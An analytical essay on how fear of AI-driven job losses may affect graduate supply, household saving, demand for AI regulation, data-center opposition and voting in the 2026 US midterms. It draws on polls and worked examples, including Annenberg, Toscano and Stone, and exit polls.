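Suppose employers hire 100,000 new programmers a year and AI reduces this to 80,000. If students overreact and only 70,000 graduate, employers can't fill 10,000 of the jobs, and hiring falls by 30,000 instead of 20,000. Fear has caused a third of the decline. The 70,000 graduates would find work easily, though, and could ask for higher pay, which would attract more students. The shortage would last several years because students choose a major long before they look for work.

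A shortage like this could also mislead researchers, because payroll data would show fewer young programmers employed whether companies had stopped hiring them or too few had graduated. Starting pay would help distinguish the two causes, since it should rise if graduates are scarce and fall if jobs are scarce. Lower enrollment can't explain much of the gap the Stanford researchers had measured by August 2026, because most students who would have started a four-year degree in 2025 would not have graduated until 2029.

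Fear could also reduce employment by reducing spending. A worker who earns $60,000 a year and expects to need six months to replace a lost job would expect to lose $30,000 in pay if she were laid off. If AI raises her estimate of the chance of losing her job this year from 5% to 10%, her expected loss grows by $1,500, or 2.5% of her pay, and she might save that much more as a precaution. In a Gallup poll, 27% of workers said they worried about becoming obsolete. If all of them saved an extra 2.5% of their pay, the total would be about 0.7% of the country's pay, or roughly 0.3% of GDP. That is enough to slow growth slightly for a year but not to cause a recession.

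The national figures showed no obvious sign of this. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, when fear of AI was high. It might have grown faster without that fear, and rich households with technology shares could have been spending more while worried workers cut back. To find out, economists would need to track whether households that became more afraid of AI then saved more than similar households that did not.

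Even if spending did fall, only half of Axios's headline would come true, because the drop would reduce growth as well as jobs, causing a slump rather than a jobless boom. Optimism about growth can also be self-fulfilling, at least for a while, because companies that expect large profits from AI build data centers, and that construction adds to GDP.

### Who wants more regulation?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. The share who said too little was 83% among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative and 43% among those who expected it to be very positive.

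The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that pessimism causes the demand for regulation. Distrust of technology companies may lead people both to expect harm from AI and to want the companies regulated.

We can still estimate an upper limit on the effect of pessimism. If the whole difference were causal and every American became very optimistic about AI, the share saying "too little" would fall from 65% to 43%, so two-thirds of the demand would remain. The 43% comes from only about 90 people and could be off by more than 10 points. Because the question was about AI's overall impact, fear of job losses would account for only part of the change.

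People can also support rules about jobs without fearing for their own. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against federal limits on state AI laws. Nationally, 76% of voters wanted the government to make employers report layoffs caused by AI. Only 27% were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and another 2% said it already had. Even if all of these people supported the rule, at least about 47% of voters supported it without being seriously worried about their own job.

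Party differences also suggest that job fears are not the main reason people want regulation. In the Annenberg survey, Democrats worried more than Republicans about losing their job or hours to AI, and more of them wanted regulation (77% to 53%). But in a Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. The 5-point difference may be due to chance, but if job fears were the main reason, Democrats should have been clearly ahead in both polls.

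For income support, there is a more direct link to fear of machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) names anxiety about automation as one of the main reasons for the popularity of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. But the paper also points out that the payment alone does not reduce inequality as measured by variance, because adding the same amount *T* to every income leaves the differences unchanged:

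Var(income + *T*) = Var(income)

For example, if one person earns $20,000 and another $100,000, a payment of $10,000 to each leaves them $80,000 apart. Inequality does fall by another common measure, the ratio of their incomes, which drops from 5 to about 3.7. The effect also depends on who funds the payments, and a tax on AI or on capital would take more from the people who gain most from automation.

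Opposition to data centers is a poor measure of job fears. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents opposed building a data center in their community. The reasons the pollsters list include the use of natural resources, local disruption, utility bills and distrust of the AI industry, but not jobs.

### Data centers and jobs in the midterms

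Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They had run ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress or governor, according to a Semafor article quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all promised to be tough on data centers, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

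In Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads calling his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Axios, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026), and Husted lost the election.

A few candidates did talk about AI and work. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability.

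Attacks on data centers may have appealed to people who were anxious about the economy in general. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls the centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates, and connects the backlash with inequality and the political influence of technology billionaires. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard voters ask who would benefit from a rapidly changing economy. In his experience, they felt a loss of control rather than anger at one specific thing AI was doing. Job fears could have contributed to that feeling, but it is hard to tell how much.

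### Did AI decide the election?

Two polls seem to conflict on how much AI influenced voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had a major or decisive influence on their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). But when Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked people what drove their vote, only 1% chose AI (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

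Both can be right, because a voter who considers prices, health care and AI all major factors may well choose prices if she has to name only one. AI could be a major factor for a majority of voters even if almost none of them call it their top issue. Buchanan's respondents did care about AI. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

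Local ballot measures offer more direct evidence, because people were voting on a single issue. The side opposing data centers won 40 of 41. These communities were not a random sample of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry about a project. The votes also provide little evidence about jobs.

The results for candidates are harder to interpret. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance ran ads against politicians they considered too close to the AI industry and, according to Gage, went "11 for 11". Both groups targeted Husted, so ten politicians lost, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from a wave in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

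The AI industry's own spending gives a better comparison because it supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded largely by technology investors and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation. Public First, funded largely by the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Party seems to have mattered more to voters than AI policy. The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. If voters had chosen mainly on AI, its candidates should have done well in both parties. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future won and a Republican backed by Public First lost.

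The wave can't explain the result of a Democratic primary. In New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of a state AI law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

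Toscano and Stone tested candidates' positions on AI in an experiment. Each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position, then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Making AI companies liable for harm to children was popular with both Trump and Harris voters. Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana opposed such candidates.

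Because the positions were randomized, the experiment can measure the effect each one had on people's answers, but not how many people would really change their vote. None of the positions was about jobs.

### Which party did voters trust on AI?

Voters were almost evenly split on which party would handle AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in a New York Times/Siena poll published in September, 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. They trailed by 7 points on the economy.

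Voters aged 18 to 29 preferred the Democrats on AI by 32 points, while those aged 45 to 64 preferred the Republicans by 15. Pessimism about AI and jobs has grown fastest among young adults, which could help Democrats. But young voters tend to favor Democrats on most issues, so the gap may have little to do with jobs.

Other polls were better for the Democrats. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that they had a significant advantage. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small advantage, and many people were unsure or trusted neither party.

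*In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports surveys in four swing districts where voters trusted Democrats more, by 7 to 10 points, to hold AI executives accountable. Tomorrow Together commissioned the surveys, and a question about holding executives accountable probably favors the party that was campaigning against them. Voters who trust a party to hold executives accountable may not think it would protect their jobs.

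### The case that AI will add jobs

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised that AI would complement people's work, not replace it, and that building data centers and power plants would create well-paid jobs. The second promise has partly come true, though mostly in temporary construction jobs. The plan also called for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI, which implies that some people will lose their jobs.

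AI investors such as Andreessen Horowitz answer fears of job losses with the lump-of-labor argument, but the industry has undermined its own case. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, told a Newsweek panel that AI executives' public warnings about job losses had reinforced people's fears. A voter who hears one executive predict an unemployment crisis and another predict plenty of work has little reason to believe the second. The industry also did little to make its case during the election. Leading the Future and Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their TV and online ads largely avoided AI, according to Curi.

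Toscano and Stone compared some of the arguments by showing voters quotes without naming the speakers. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wanted to cut red tape so that American companies could win, and 35% agreed. More people (44%) agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Each quote combined several claims and neither was about the number of jobs, so the result is only weak evidence that warnings about work persuade more people than promises of growth.

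### Laws on AI and work

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban could have covered state rules on how employers use AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders later tried again to limit state laws and failed. Trump then ordered his advisers to propose a national framework that would place only a small burden on companies.

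The reporting rule that 76% of voters supported has backing from both parties. Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies and federal agencies tell the government about layoffs caused by AI. These reports would give a fuller count than companies' voluntary announcements, but employers would still decide which layoffs to attribute to AI. The reports would also miss jobs that companies never advertise.
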